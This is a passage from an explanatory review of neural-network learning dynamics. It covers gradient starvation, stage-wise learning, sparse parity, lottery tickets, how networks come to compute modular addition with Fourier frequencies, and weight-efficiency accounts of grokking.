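In every row of the table, the weak feature could have reached 100% on its own, but it stopped short because the strong feature helped remove the error driving both. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation* in a study of how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the network's final response to the second. This happens even with additive growth, where the weak feature ends with a share of *s*₂/(*s*₁ + *s*₂), which is 1/3 here and would be 1/11 if *s*₁ were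 10.

*Gradient Starvation* demonstrates the effect with a network of 500 hidden neurons that sorts points on a plane into two classes. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. After a slight shift let a line separate the points by a narrow margin, the network relied on horizontal position alone. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curve. A penalty on large outputs did, because it stopped the network from becoming ever more confident using only horizontal position. The penalty's success is better evidence for starvation than the neglect itself, since many things could cause a network to neglect a feature.

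The accompanying theorem assumes lazy training, two classes and two features whose effects overlap. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't explicitly show the gradients shrinking during training.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes a more extreme case. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, with a 0 always next to a car and a 1 always next to a truck, so either half was enough to classify it. The trained networks still classified perfectly when the researchers randomised the photographs, but did no better than chance when they randomised the digits. However, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examined the strongest components of the weights in networks trained on this task, and found that the networks generally do learn features of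 the photographs.

A starved rule loses even though it fits every training example at least as well as its rival. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a task in which the correct answer depends on whether two inputs differ, while a third input is correlated with the answer. Neither of the first two inputs predicts the answer by itself, so the third has an early advantage. In one run, with a correlation strength of only 0.1, the network's use of this shortcut grew exponentially and suppressed the correct rule. The paper suggests that small starting weights slow the learning of the correct rule further.

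Under different assumptions, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds that training on the whole dataset at once favours shortcuts, but the randomness of small batches favours features that are strictly correct. It assumes that a network contains separate subnetworks for the different features, which is close to assuming that the candidates already exist. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) compares how several update rules respond to this kind of competition, and distinguishes the responses they share from those that depend on the optimiser. Nobody seems to have a general account of when training favours shortcuts.

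### Learning one piece at a time

Starvation affects features that explain the same error. If the strongest feature explains only part of the error, the remaining error keeps strengthening the weaker features, and the network learns them in sequence. The clearest examples are *deep linear networks*, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinear parts. They can compute only linear functions, but their weights multiply one another, so the weights grow much as they do in the two-feature example. Simon and colleagues trace the main result to Saxe and colleagues, who showed in 2014 that these networks learn the patterns linking inputs to outputs one at a time, strongest first.

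The delay between learning one pattern and the next follows from exponential growth. Weights that start at a small size *ε* grow roughly like *εe*^(*st*) for a pattern of strength *s*, so they reach size 1 at a time of about ln(1/*ε*)/*s*. With *ε* = 0.001, this time is about 3.5 for a pattern of strength 2 and 6.9 for a pattern of strength 1. When the stronger pattern's weights reach size 1, the weaker one's are still at about 0.03. The loss therefore stays flat, drops, and stays flat again before the next drop.

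Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extend this account to several other kinds of network, including simplified versions of the attention used in transformers. On each plateau, the network is near a *saddle point*, where all the slopes are almost zero but the loss can still fall in some directions, as at the top of a mountain pass. There it computes a function that a smaller network, with fewer neurons or attention heads, could also compute. Each drop in the loss brings one or a few more of these units into use. In this theory, a function is simple if it needs few units, which may not match other measures of simplicity, such as description length.

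The order of learning can also come from the starting weights instead of the data. In the attention networks that Zhang and colleagues analysed, a unit's growth rate depends roughly on the square of its size. If two such units start at 0.010 and 0.009, the second is still at about 0.08 when the first reaches 1, so a small lead has become a twelvefold one. This explains why, in their simulations, giving all the patterns equal strength removed every plateau after the first in a linear network but only shortened the plateaus in an attention network.

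Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, describe a process that looks even more like testing. They divide the neurons of a two-layer network into *active* ones, which affect the output, and *dormant* ones, whose weights are still close to zero. Training then alternates between two phases:

1. Each dormant neuron separately turns towards whatever input pattern best matches the *residual*, the part of the target that the active neurons have not yet explained. Its size grows at a rate that depends on how good the match is, and the first to pass a threshold becomes active.
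2. The active neurons adjust together until the loss stops falling. This leaves a new residual for the remaining dormant neurons to match.

The procedure also predicts the order in which networks learning modular addition acquire different frequencies.

In this process, the residual serves as evidence and the dormant neurons serve as candidates. The process is closer to assembling an explanation from parts than to choosing among finished hypotheses, because each dormant neuron is a candidate for only one piece of a rule and changes direction while it is being tested against the residual. Neurons that stay dormant in one round can become active in a later one if they match what is left of the residual.

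From outside, the result can still look like a series of hypotheses, as it did when networks learned to label bugs. Boyd-Meredith, Holobetz and Saxe (2025), in *Stage-like Emergence of Task Strategies in Animals and in Neural Networks*, trained mice to lick a water spout in one of two zones of a virtual corridor, where a pattern on the wall showed which zone held the reward. The mice first licked everywhere, then in both zones, then in the second zone only if the first had given no reward, and finally only in the correct zone. A small network trained by gradient descent went through the same four strategies, and its learning slowed near saddle points. However, the strategies it learned depended on how the researchers encoded its inputs. For instance, they gave it a memory of earlier rewards to obtain the third strategy. The match also doesn't rule out that the mice had hypotheses.

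Most of these results assume very small starting weights and infinitely small training steps. Large random starting weights generally remove the stages. Kunin and colleagues prove that their procedure matches gradient descent for one very simple kind of linear network, in the limit of vanishing starting weights, and rely on conjectures and simulations for the others. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that deep nonlinear networks favour simple structure as they leave the first saddle point, but *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes the rest of training as an open problem, especially for deeper networks. Many loss curves also show no visible steps. Kunin and colleagues suggest that a smooth curve could be the sum of many small steps, which is possible but makes the theory harder to refute.

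### Do networks find rules by random trial?

A long plateau followed by a sudden drop could also mean that the network tries rules at random until one works. Barak, Edelman and colleagues examined this possibility in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), using a task called *sparse parity*. The input is a string of random bits, and the answer is whether the number of 1s in a few relevant positions is odd or even. With 50 bits and 3 relevant positions, there are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 possible sets of positions. A rule that uses two of the right positions and one wrong one is correct exactly half the time, which is no better than chance, so a nearly correct guess doesn't help to find the right set. Random guessing would take about 19,600 attempts on average.

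Many kinds of network solved problems like this, usually after a long period at chance accuracy. But the timing did not fit random guessing. Guessing sometimes succeeds immediately, while none of a million runs finished much earlier than usual. When the researchers repeated training from the same starting weights with different random examples, it took about the same time, so the length of the period at chance depended mostly on those weights. Very wide networks also gained less speed than they would have if each neuron were guessing independently.

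The networks instead use a weak signal in the gradient. In a smaller case, the input has five bits, each written as +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the parity of two of them. A single neuron with all its weights set to 1 outputs the sum of the bits when this is positive and 0 otherwise. With a loss that rewards agreement with the correct answer, the average slope is about −0.19 for each relevant weight and +0.06 for each irrelevant one. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so the relevant weights rise from the first step and the others fall, even though this neuron could never compute the parity by itself. Barak and colleagues call such a difference a *Fourier gap*. With more bits the gap gets smaller, and a network has to accumulate the signal over many noisy steps.

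This accumulation was visible in the weights. While accuracy stayed at chance, the largest change in any weight since the start of training kept growing, in a way that distinguished these networks from ones trained on random labels. That change is therefore a *progress measure*, a quantity computed from a network's internals that tracks a solution forming before behaviour changes. Each training step adjusts the weights for all 50 positions at once, so the network never adopts one of the 19,600 sets and then rejects it.

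The proof for ordinary two-layer networks covers fewer settings than the experiments. It requires specially chosen starting weights and batches large enough for the relevant positions to stand out after one step, but some networks in the experiments learned from one example at a time. Training time also grew faster on larger problems than expected from the trend on small ones.

Later work examined what makes such rules easier or harder to find. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* introduces a measure called the *leap*, roughly the largest number of new inputs that a network must discover together before it gets any further signal. A parity of three bits has a leap of 3. If the rule also provides a signal for the first bit alone, and then for the first two together, the leap is 1. The paper conjectures that training time grows with the number of inputs *d* as *d* raised to the power of the leap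 or 2, whichever is larger. For 50 inputs, that gives 125,000 for the parity and 2,500 for the second rule, ignoring constants and slower-growing factors. The paper proves a version of this conjecture for two-layer networks under extra technical assumptions.

The structure of the data also matters. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) finds that when many inputs are copies or noisy versions of a few hidden variables, the number of examples needed to learn parity barely grows as more inputs are added. By contrast, *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports work showing that transformers are so strongly biased towards simple functions that they fail to learn some specially constructed noisy, parity-like datasets.

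### Lottery tickets

Weak signals at the start of training raise the possibility that the winning solution is already partly there. In a well-known version of this idea, *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), by Frankle and Carbin, proposed that a large network with random starting weights contains a small subnetwork that could learn the task about as well by itself. To find one of these "winning tickets", researchers train the full network, delete the weights that end up closest to zero, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and train again, often repeating the process several times. The tickets matched the full network's test accuracy in a similar number of training steps, and some learned faster and generalised better.

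Follow-up work made the stronger claim that some subnetworks need no training at all. Choosing which weights to delete takes the place of adjusting them. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) describes a large image classifier with random weights, in which one subnetwork matched a smaller trained classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. *LotteryCodec* (2025) recounts proofs that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork approximating any given target network. But such a network also contains the wrong rules, so, as with the typewriter, the presence of the right one is weak evidence that training tests any of them.

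The original tickets have a similar problem, since researchers identify them using a network that has already learned the task. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) measured how much structure exists beforehand by looking for places in the starting weights where the pattern of signs was at most one change away from a pattern that computes a useful feature. Tickets and randomly chosen subnetworks had almost exactly the same number of these near-matches, but in different places. In the tickets, 69% of the places that ended up computing a feature had been near-matches at the start, compared with 55% in the random subnetworks. The figure was 79% for tickets whose weights the researchers reset to their values after ten passes through the data, rather than to their starting values.

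Starting weights seem to give some solutions a modest advantage, and early training adds to it. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) still calls the lottery ticket idea a hypothesis, with substantial support that varies between architectures. Even where the hypothesis holds, a ticket is a set of weights that can learn a rule, and those weights may not compute anything like the rule until training has changed them.

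## Candidate solutions competing inside one network trained on modular addition

Researchers learn little from lottery ticket experiments about how a rule takes shape, because they rarely know what the finished computation looks like in the weights. Modular addition is the best-studied exception. The task is to compute (*x* + *y*) mod *p*, the remainder when *x* + *y* is divided by *p*, so with *p* = 7 the answer to 3 + 5 is 1. Researchers know in some detail how small networks do this, so they can go back through the checkpoints of a training run and measure how much of the computation was in the weights before it showed in the network's answers.

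### Adding numbers by rotation

The numbers 0 to 6 can be spaced evenly round a circle, 360°/7 or about 51.4° apart. The number 3 is then at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. These angles add up to 411.4°, which is one full turn plus 51.4°, the position of 1. Going past a full turn has the same effect as wrapping round at 7.

A trained network represents each number by the coordinates of its point on the circle, which are the cosine and sine of its angle. It combines them using two standard identities:

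cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

For 3 + 5, the cosine is (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) = 0.62 and the sine is 0.78, which are the coordinates of the point for 1. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between this point and the answer's point, so only the correct answer scores 1.

The numbers can also go round the circle in a different order. At *frequency* *k*, each step is a turn of *k* × 51.4°, so at frequency 2 the order is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. The angles still add up correctly. Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 are mirror images of 3, 2 and 1, which leaves three different circles for *p* = 7, and (*p* − 1)/2 for any odd prime. These are the scores for 3 + 5:

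| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Each frequency alone ranks the correct answer first, but only by 0.38. The closest wrong answers differ between frequencies, so adding all three raises the margin to 3.5.

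### Finding the algorithm before it shows

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reported this algorithm in a one-layer transformer trained with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. The network soon got all its training sums right, but took around 10,000 passes through the data to reach nearly full accuracy on the others.

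The trained network relied on five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A formula using only these five cosines explained 95% of the variance in its output scores. With so many numbers on the circle, a single frequency would score some wrong answers almost as high as the correct one. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so the two frequencies together rule it out.

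A regular pattern in the weights might have no effect on the answers, so Nanda and colleagues also used *ablation*, which means removing or overwriting part of a network to see which behaviour depends on it. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the output scores clearly raised the loss, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. In four more training runs with different random seeds, removing all the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than the loss of 4.7 from giving every answer equal probability.

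They then applied the same ablations to earlier checkpoints, which gave them two progress measures. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the scores. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training sums with the key frequencies removed, and it rises as the network comes to depend on them.

| Passes through the data | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
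|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 (memorisation) | Falls | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| 1,400–9,400 (circuit formation) | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall | Flat |
| 9,400–14,000 (cleanup) | Low | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

In the middle phase, the network's answers hardly changed, but the way it produced them did. It came to rely on the key frequencies for sums it had already memorised. By the time test accuracy jumped, the general algorithm was largely in place, and weight decay was removing what remained of the memorising solution. (The grokking experiments in the next section examine why this takes so long.)

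A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, notes that researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. The five winning frequencies will appear to grow during training if they are picked out afterwards and traced backwards. Nanda and colleagues partly avoid this problem by calculating the excluded loss for all 56 frequencies and taking the largest, which gave broadly similar curves. This version still requires knowing that frequencies are what to look for, and neither version predicts when the jump will happen.

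The runs also differed in which frequencies they ended up using:

| Run | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

All five networks learned modular addition, but no frequency appears in more than two of the five runs. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) compared whole groups of neurons instead of single ones and found that networks with different attention designs learn the same algorithm. Researchers had previously thought that these networks learned different algorithms, which they called Clock and Pizza. If the 2025 finding is right, the main open question is why each run settles on particular frequencies.

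### Which frequencies survive

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied this competition in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, using addition modulo 59, which allows 29 frequencies. Their network stored each number as an *embedding*, a list of 128 adjustable values. They measured the strength of every frequency in the embeddings throughout training. All 29 had similar strengths at the start, but usually only three to five remained by the end.

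The presence of all 29 frequencies at the start is weak evidence that the network held 29 candidates, because any list of random numbers is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Small differences in starting strength also affected which frequencies survived, which is more informative. Across 10 sets of starting embeddings, with 50 training runs for each, the correlation between a frequency's initial strength and how often it survived was 0.85. Ding and colleagues also changed the strength of one frequency and left the others alone. That frequency survived almost every time when they made it much stronger than the rest, and rarely when they made it much weaker. This intervention is better evidence than the correlation because it shows that initial strength affects survival.

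Frequencies that shrank more slowly in the first few steps also survived more often. A simple classifier using each frequency's early strength and rate of change predicted whether it would survive with 83.8% accuracy. That accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the tested frequencies survived. If four of the 29 survive, predicting that none will is right 86% of the time.

The surviving circles also depend on one another. When Ding and colleagues kept one circle and removed the others, the network could not do the task. With two circles the loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero. They also removed frequencies from the starting embeddings before training as usual. When they left only the frequency that had ended up strongest in an earlier run, others grew back from zero and the network finished with four circles. When they left the two strongest,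 the network learned well with only those two, and faster than normal. Two frequencies chosen at random were not enough, and at least three circles survived. A third circle therefore isn't always necessary, and they suspect that networks tend towards redundant solutions.

"Survival of the Fittest Representation" compares the Fourier frequencies in a network's embeddings to species competing for limited resources. More frequencies survived when the embeddings had more dimensions, and fewer survived as weight decay increased. With no weight decay, every frequency survived and the network failed to generalise. A set of linear equations closely reproduced the rise and fall of the frequencies. In these equations, some pairs of frequencies appear to help each other and others appear to compete. But a good fit doesn't show that one frequency causes another to shrink, and a more detailed study of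 single neurons suggests that this doesn't happen early in training.

### How one neuron settles on one frequency

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account so far in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on addition modulo 23. Most runs used the complete table of 529 sums, so they showed how the network organised itself but left no unseen sums to test it on. Almost every neuron learned weights that followed a wave of a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies.

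A neuron with frequency *k* has an input weight of roughly cos(*ωx* + *φ*) for each number *x*, where *ω* = 2π*k*/*p*. The *phase* *φ* sets how far along the wave starts. The neuron adds its weights for *x* and *y* and passes the total through a nonlinear function. If that function is squaring, the result is

[cos(*ωx* + *φ*) + cos(*ωy* + *φ*)]² = 2 cos²(*ω*(*x* − *y*)/2) × [1 + cos(*ω*(*x* + *y*) + 2*φ*)]

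Squaring turns separate waves in *x* and *y* into a wave in their sum, but it also doubles the phase from *φ* to 2*φ*. The neuron's output weights must therefore have a phase of 2*φ* to match this wave. He and colleagues found this relation in neuron after neuron of the trained network.

The neurons in the experiment used ReLU, a function that outputs its input when it is positive and 0 otherwise. After training, the researchers replaced ReLU with other functions. The network still got every sum right when the new function squared its input or took its absolute value, but did no better than chance when the function cubed its input or left it unchanged. The functions that worked all have a component that is the same for positive and negative inputs of equal size, and this component mixes *x* and *y* as required.

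With matching phases, each neuron adds three waves to the score for a possible answer *j*. One is cos(*ω*(*x* + *y* − *j*)), which is highest at the correct answer whatever the phase. The other two depend on *φ* and can favour wrong answers. But the phases of neurons with the same frequency are spread evenly round the circle, so the unwanted waves cancel when the network adds the neurons up. He and colleagues call this a majority vote. They prove that if the phases are perfectly balanced and all frequencies are equally represented, the total score is proportional to

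−1 + *p*/2 (if *j* is the correct answer) + *p*/4 (if *j* = 2*x* mod *p*) + *p*/4 (if *j* = 2*y* mod *p*)

For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the correct answer 8 scores 10.5, the wrong answers 6 and 10 score 4.75 each, and every other answer scores −1. The peaks at 6 and 10 come from the factor involving *x* − *y*, which no choice of phases removes. They do no harm once the weights are large enough for the gap in scores to give the correct answer a probability close to 1.

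This also explains why it helps to have many frequencies. He and colleagues built networks by hand with 128 neurons and calculated the average loss for different numbers of frequencies:

| Frequencies used | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 0.00000003 |
| All 11 | Less than 0.00000000000001 |

The networks studied by Nanda and by Ding kept far fewer of their possible frequencies than He and colleagues' network did. One likely reason is that their neurons all read from the same embeddings, so a frequency that disappears from the embeddings is lost to every neuron. In He and colleagues' network, each neuron has its own weight for each number, so a frequency that loses in one neuron can win in another.

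Before training, every neuron contains all 11 frequencies. Each has an input magnitude *α*, an output magnitude *β* and a misalignment *D*, which is twice the input phase minus the output phase. As long as the weights are small, gradient descent with squaring neurons approximately follows these equations:

d*α*/d*t* = 2*pαβ* cos *D*

d*β*/d*t* = *pα*² cos *D*

d*D*/d*t* = −*p*(4*β* + *α*²/*β*) sin *D*

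A frequency grows when its misalignment is below 90° and shrinks when it is above. The misalignment moves towards zero, and moves faster as the magnitudes increase. The equations for each frequency don't depend on the others, so the frequencies race without slowing each other down.

Small initial advantages still matter a great deal. A lead in magnitude widens quickly, as it does between units in an attention network. Initial alignment also matters: if two frequencies start with the same output magnitude, one perfectly aligned (*α* = *β*) and the other 90° out of alignment, the second grows only 3.8-fold in the time the first grows 100-fold.

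He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, although the ticket here is a frequency's starting magnitude and phase, not a subnetwork. Their proof assumes that all frequencies start with equal magnitudes, neurons square their input, training uses the full table, and starting weights are very small. Under these assumptions, the frequency with the smallest misalignment dominates with high probability, and the proof gives an upper limit on how long this takes. The evidence that a larger starting magnitude also helps comes from the equations and simulations. In practice, squaring made training unstable because a few neurons outgrew the rest.

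A ReLU neuron does not always settle on a single frequency. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proves that a network with just one ReLU neuron and no weight decay can fail to do so from a range of starting weights that random initialisation has a real chance of producing. The neuron may stop responding to any input, or it may respond to only one entry of the table and memorise it. In both cases its weights can end up divided equally among all the frequencies. This shows that the tidy pattern in wide networks is not a general consequence of gradient descent on this task. It is not a counterexample to the majority vote, because a single neuron could never learn the whole table.

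### Memorising with a noisy version of the rule

To study generalisation, He and colleagues trained another network on 75% of the table, with strong weight decay. They describe three stages.

1. The network fits all its training sums by about step 2,200. Test accuracy reaches about 70%, but only because the network treats *x* + *y* and *y* + *x* as the same input. It fails on sums that it has seen in neither order. The frequencies in each neuron are already growing at different rates, and one is starting to stand out.
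2. The loss keeps pushing the weights up while weight decay removes the weaker frequencies from each neuron. The test loss falls sharply until about step 10,000.
3. The training loss is now so low that weight decay is the main influence. The weights shrink, and test accuracy creeps up to 100%.

During the first stage, the network learned sums that appeared in both orders before sums that appeared in only one. Its accuracy on the single-order sums fell to zero by about step 1,000 and then recovered. Learning the two-order sums first fits Chatterjee's account of shared gradients.

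This account differs from that of Nanda and colleagues, who describe a memorising solution and a generalising one as separate components, with one replacing the other. In the account by He and colleagues, the network memorises using a "perturbed" version of the general solution, in which each neuron mixes the right frequency with others. It then generalises largely by removing those other frequencies from the same solution. Both accounts may be right for the networks they describe, since one network trained on 30% of a large table and the other on 75% of a very small one. But the difference shows how hard it is to count the candidate solutions in a set of weights, even when researchers understand the final algorithm.

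In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain why the candidates are frequencies, whereas earlier theories assumed that frequencies were the right way to describe the weights. The paper starts from how often each answer occurs with each pair of inputs in the training data, and shows that these statistics alone make small weights grow in separate waves. Weight decay then sets a threshold, and if none of a neuron's frequencies grows fast enough to pass it, the whole neuron shrinks towards zero.

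One experiment trained networks on 80% of the modular addition table, with random answers assigned to a tenth of those sums. Without weight decay, a network learned every training answer, including the random ones, but got 0% of the test sums right. A little weight decay gave nearly full accuracy on both sets. With five times as much, the network still generalised but no longer reproduced the random answers. With ten times as much, it did not learn at all. The neurons closest to a single frequency grew almost entirely because of the correctly labelled sums.

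### What the examples can and cannot decide

The requirement for literal hypothesis testing with the best support here is that a candidate exists before the network adopts it. Nanda and colleagues found a structure that already computed much of the general rule while test accuracy was still low, and ablation showed that the network was using it. This is also good evidence that partial solutions can coexist in one set of weights.

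A pattern that fits only one or two sums gets little reinforcement from the other training examples, and weight decay can remove it, as happened to the random answers. Evidence from the training examples and the preference for small weights therefore both help determine whether the network memorises sums or uses frequencies.

The full addition table modulo a prime contains no evidence for one frequency over another, such as 14 over 15. For example, multiplying every number in the table modulo 7 by 2, wrapping round as usual, turns 3 + 5 = 1 into 6 + 3 = 2, which is also correct. The same is true of every other entry, so the table as a whole is unchanged, but a wave of frequency 1 has become a wave of frequency 2. For any prime *p*, some multiplication of this kind turns any frequency into any other. An incomplete training set may favour some frequencies slightly, but only because of which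 sums happen to be missing.

The rest is mostly luck, and not only in the starting weights. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 9,973 with the examples in a fixed order. When the order followed a regular stride, the 14 strongest frequencies could all be predicted from the stride. A fixed random order produced a different set. The training method matters too. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks needed an average of 6.7 frequencies to keep 95% of their test accuracy after ordinary training with the Adam optimiser, and 9.3 after training with an alternative learning rule called DFC.

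Each losing frequency would have worked as well as the winners if it had started with their advantages, so it does not lose by making mistakes. The winners work together as one solution, and the closest thing to a test is whether the network has enough of them. When Ding and colleagues left the network with a single circle, the remaining error was large enough to bring other frequencies back from zero, so a frequency's disappearance is not always final. This resembles how dormant neurons grow to reduce the error that the active ones leave.

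The choice of frequencies can still affect behaviour outside the addition table. *Attacking the Representation Manifold* searched for small changes to the embeddings that would make a trained network give wrong answers. The most effective changes targeted the frequencies the network used. How well an attack on one network worked against another depended on how many frequencies the two networks shared.

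## Grokking experiments that set memorisation against a general rule

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied was already getting every training sum right while it was developing the general algorithm for modular addition, so mistakes on the training examples can't have driven the change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argued that the change instead depends on how large the weights have to be for the memorised solution and for the general one.

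The loss can keep falling after accuracy reaches 100%, because it also depends on how much probability the network gives the correct answer. The *softmax* function turns the network's scores for the possible answers into probabilities. Suppose there are 113 possible answers and the correct one scores *m* higher than each of the others. The loss is then ln(1 + 112*e*⁻ᵐ), which is 0.56 for a lead of 5, 0.005 for a lead of 10 and 0.00003 for a lead of 15. The answer is right in all three cases, but gradient descent keeps increasing the lead, usually by making the weights larger. Weight decay shrinks the weights, and training settles where the two effects balance.

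A solution is more *efficient* if it produces the same scores with smaller weights. Suppose a generalising and a memorising solution give identical scores on the training examples, so that only their combined strength affects the training loss. Alone at full strength, the generalising solution has squared weights that sum to 1, and the memorising solution has squared weights that sum to 4. The total weight penalty depends on how they share the work:

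| Generalising share | Memorising share | Penalty if each solution has one layer | Penalty if each has two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 0% | 100% | 4.00 | 4.0 |

With one layer, halving a solution's strength halves its weights and cuts its penalty to a quarter, so a mixture of the memorising and general solutions has the lowest penalty. With two layers, halving the strength only halves the penalty, and dropping the memorising solution completely gives the lowest penalty. Varma and colleagues prove more generally that only the most efficient solution remains if doubling its weights multiplies its output by at least four. Otherwise, the less efficient solutions keep a smaller share.

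Efficiency explains why the generalising solution eventually replaces memorisation, but the delay also requires the network to learn the generalising solution more slowly. To test whether these two conditions are enough, Varma and colleagues ran a simulation in which both solutions were fixed lookup tables and gradient descent adjusted only their strengths. Each strength was a product of two numbers, so it grew slowly if one of them started small. When the generalising table was more efficient but slower, it grew little until about step 2,500 and then replaced the memorising one. When it was less efficient, the test loss never fell. When the two tables grew at the same speed, the test loss fell along with the training loss, without a delay. The simulation shows that the explanation is coherent, but it can't show that real networks contain two such separate parts, because the researchers built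 those parts into the simulation.

### The critical dataset size

The relative efficiency of the two solutions should depend on the amount of data. A general rule that already gives the right answer to a new training example needs no extra weight to fit it, but a memorising solution has to store the example, so its weights must grow. As an invented example, suppose that reaching a given confidence incurs a weight penalty of 3,000 units for the general rule, however many examples there are, and 2 units per example for the memorising solution. With 1,000 examples, memorising has the lower penalty, at 2,000 units. With 2,000 examples, its penalty rises to 4,000 units and the rule's is lower. The two penalties are equal at 1,500 examples, which is the *critical dataset size*.

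Stronger weight decay multiplies both penalties by the same amount, so it shouldn't move this point. It may only change how quickly the network reaches the solution with the smaller penalty.

Varma and colleagues tested the assumption about efficiency on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random answers, so that these could only memorise. They trained others on large parts of the table to get networks that used the general algorithm almost exclusively, and checked that the algorithm's waves accounted for more than 95% of the size of the scores. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same scores, but the generalising networks did not. Both kinds varied a lot between random seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than some of the generalising ones.

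The theory also predicted two behaviours that nobody had reported before. In the first, *ungrokking*, a network that has learned the general rule should lose it if training continues on fewer examples than the critical size, because memorising then becomes more efficient than using the rule. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table of 12,769 sums and then continued on random subsets, some with only about 400 sums. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy dropped to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The drop was sharp and came at almost the same size for every strength of weight decay. They found the same pattern in most of the other arithmetic tasks they tried.

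Ungrokking doesn't fit well with the idea that networks test hypotheses. The general rule still gives the right answer to every sum in the smaller dataset, but the network loses the rule anyway, because memorising a few hundred answers takes smaller weights than implementing the rule. In this account, the evidence matters mainly because it determines how large the weights must be to memorise it.

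The other prediction, *semi-grokking*, was less definite because the two solutions are about equally efficient near the critical size, so training could end with either one or a mixture. A mixture would show up as a late rise to middling test accuracy. The researchers trained 200 networks, each on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, and at least 6 ended this way. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for a long time before generalising fully. One run with 1,532 sums reached about 55% after 8 million passes through the data, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100%. The researchers suspect it had found a more efficient version of the general algorithm, but they did not identify one.

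These experiments also revealed a problem with the idea of a single critical size. A network that started from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy after training on roughly 2,000 sums. Networks that started from the general rule and partly lost it ended at the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. If training always found the more efficient solution, the starting point would not matter. Varma and colleagues accept that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the path of training affect which versions of each solution a network finds.

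### Other explanations of the delay

The efficiency account depends on weight decay, but networks can grok without it, as in the best-known run by Power and colleagues. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent already tends somewhat towards efficient solutions, and that weight decay adds to this tendency. This may be right, but other factors could also explain why networks take so long to generalise.

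One explanation of grokking is a move from lazy to rich training, in which the network learns useful features only after it has fitted the training data. If this is strictly true, the features should not improve until test accuracy starts to rise. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Two Speeds of Learning*. They divided each network into its final layer, called the *readout*, and the earlier layers, which produce a *representation* of the input. They then projected the representations at random onto fewer and fewer dimensions and recorded how many were needed to keep inputs with different answers separable. A lower number means the representation is better organised for the task.

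They tracked this number in networks learning modular addition, combinations of permutations, and sparse parity. For training inputs, between about 20% and 80% of the total improvement came before test accuracy began to rise. For test inputs, the figure was between about 5% and 50%. The strict version of the lazy-to-rich account is therefore wrong for these networks, although a looser version could hold in some cases, since 5% is close to zero.

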